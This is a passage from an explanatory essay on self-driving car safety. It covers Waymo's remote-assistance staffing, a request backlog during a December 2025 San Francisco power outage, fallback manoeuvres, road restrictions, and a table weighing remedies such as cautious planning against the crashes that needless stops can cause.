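Remote staff can serve a large fleet only if its cars seldom need help at the same time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43, which together drive more than four million miles a week. Waymo says most requests are resolved before an agent answers. But neither Waymo nor the other six companies that Markey's office questioned publish how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies' safety records depend on it.

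On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

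A queue like this can grow quickly. If each answer takes 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour. If cars send 12,000 requests an hour, 3,600 are waiting after the first hour, and the next car to send one waits about 26 minutes.

San Francisco emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that city officials and Waymo agree that the company relies too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

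Waymo's remedy was to reduce its cars' requests for remote help. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager says the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars don't need to contact remote staff at traffic lights that have lost power. This prevents the queue of requests but also removes a human check, so the cars must be able to handle these intersections safely on their own.

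Designers also have to decide what a car does if nobody answers. Aurora told Markey that its trucks would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Safety then depends on the choice of minimal risk condition, which can be wrong for the situation.

### Keeping the car off some roads

The simplest remedy is to keep a system out of the situations it handles badly. Engineers call the conditions in which a system may drive its *operational design domain*. The reason that restricting it works is easiest to see in a formula for the harm a fleet causes:

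$$\text{harm} = \sum_s f_s \, m_s \, h_s$$

The harm self-driving cars cause in a given kind of situation depends on how often they meet it, how often they mishandle it, and how much harm results on average when they do. A better objective makes mishandling less common, but engineers have to find out what is wrong with the current one before they can improve it. A restriction keeps the cars out of the situation entirely. When Waymo took its cars off freeways in 2026, the cars only had to identify which road they were on to avoid mishandling closed freeway lanes, whether the cause was failing to recognise the closures or giving them too low a priority.

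A restriction gives protection only while it is in place. Waymo lifted its first freeway restrictions after making changes, and seven cars drove into closed lanes on 18 May. It restricted freeway driving again and resumed it in June after a software update, but cars entered closed lanes again that autumn, according to the recall documents that Rivers cites. A restriction gives engineers time to find the fault, but its success doesn't show that they have found it.

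A car also has to know in advance where a restriction applies. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map, but school buses stop on ordinary residential streets. Banning cars from every street with a bus route would shut down much of the service at the start and end of the school day. Weather is even harder to plan for, because a road can flood after a car has turned onto it.

People still make the trips. A 12-mile trip takes 12 minutes on the freeway at 60 mph, but 36 minutes on city streets at an average of 20 mph, with far more intersections and pedestrians on the way. Some passengers will take a human-driven car instead, which may be more dangerous than the robotaxi was.

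### Comparing the costs

| Remedy | Lost progress | Needless stops | Human workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design with worst-case planning | Detours around anything unfamiliar | Likely if every route looks uncertain | None, unless the robot asks its designer |
| Ranked rules and safe distances | Whenever a higher rule is at stake | When the car wrongly detects a violation | Choosing and revising the order |
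| CVaR | 0.4 points on standard scenes and 1.3 on hard ones in Zhao and colleagues' tests | Not measured separately | None while driving |
| Remote help | Seconds per question, but much longer in a backlog | While the car waits for an answer | About 70 Waymo agents on duty |
| Restricted roads | Longer trips, or no service | None from the restriction itself | Deciding when to lift it |

Researchers haven't tested these remedies against each other on the same roads, so the table can't show which has the smallest drawbacks. Needless stops are probably the easiest drawback to underestimate. Suppose a more cautious planner makes a car stop needlessly once every 100 miles, and one such stop in 20,000 leads to a rear-end crash with an injury. At four million miles a week, the fleet would make 40,000 needless stops and have two injury crashes as a result. That is 0.5 per million miles, compared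 with 0.67 from all causes for Waymo's cars. To be worthwhile, the extra caution would have to prevent more injuries than the needless stops cause.

The harm a stop can do depends on the road. On a quiet street with a 25 mph limit, a car that stops to wait for an answer usually causes only a short delay, but on a freeway it can cause a serious crash. Remedies that rely on stopping, including remote help and cautious planning, are therefore safer when combined with a rule that keeps the car on slower streets.
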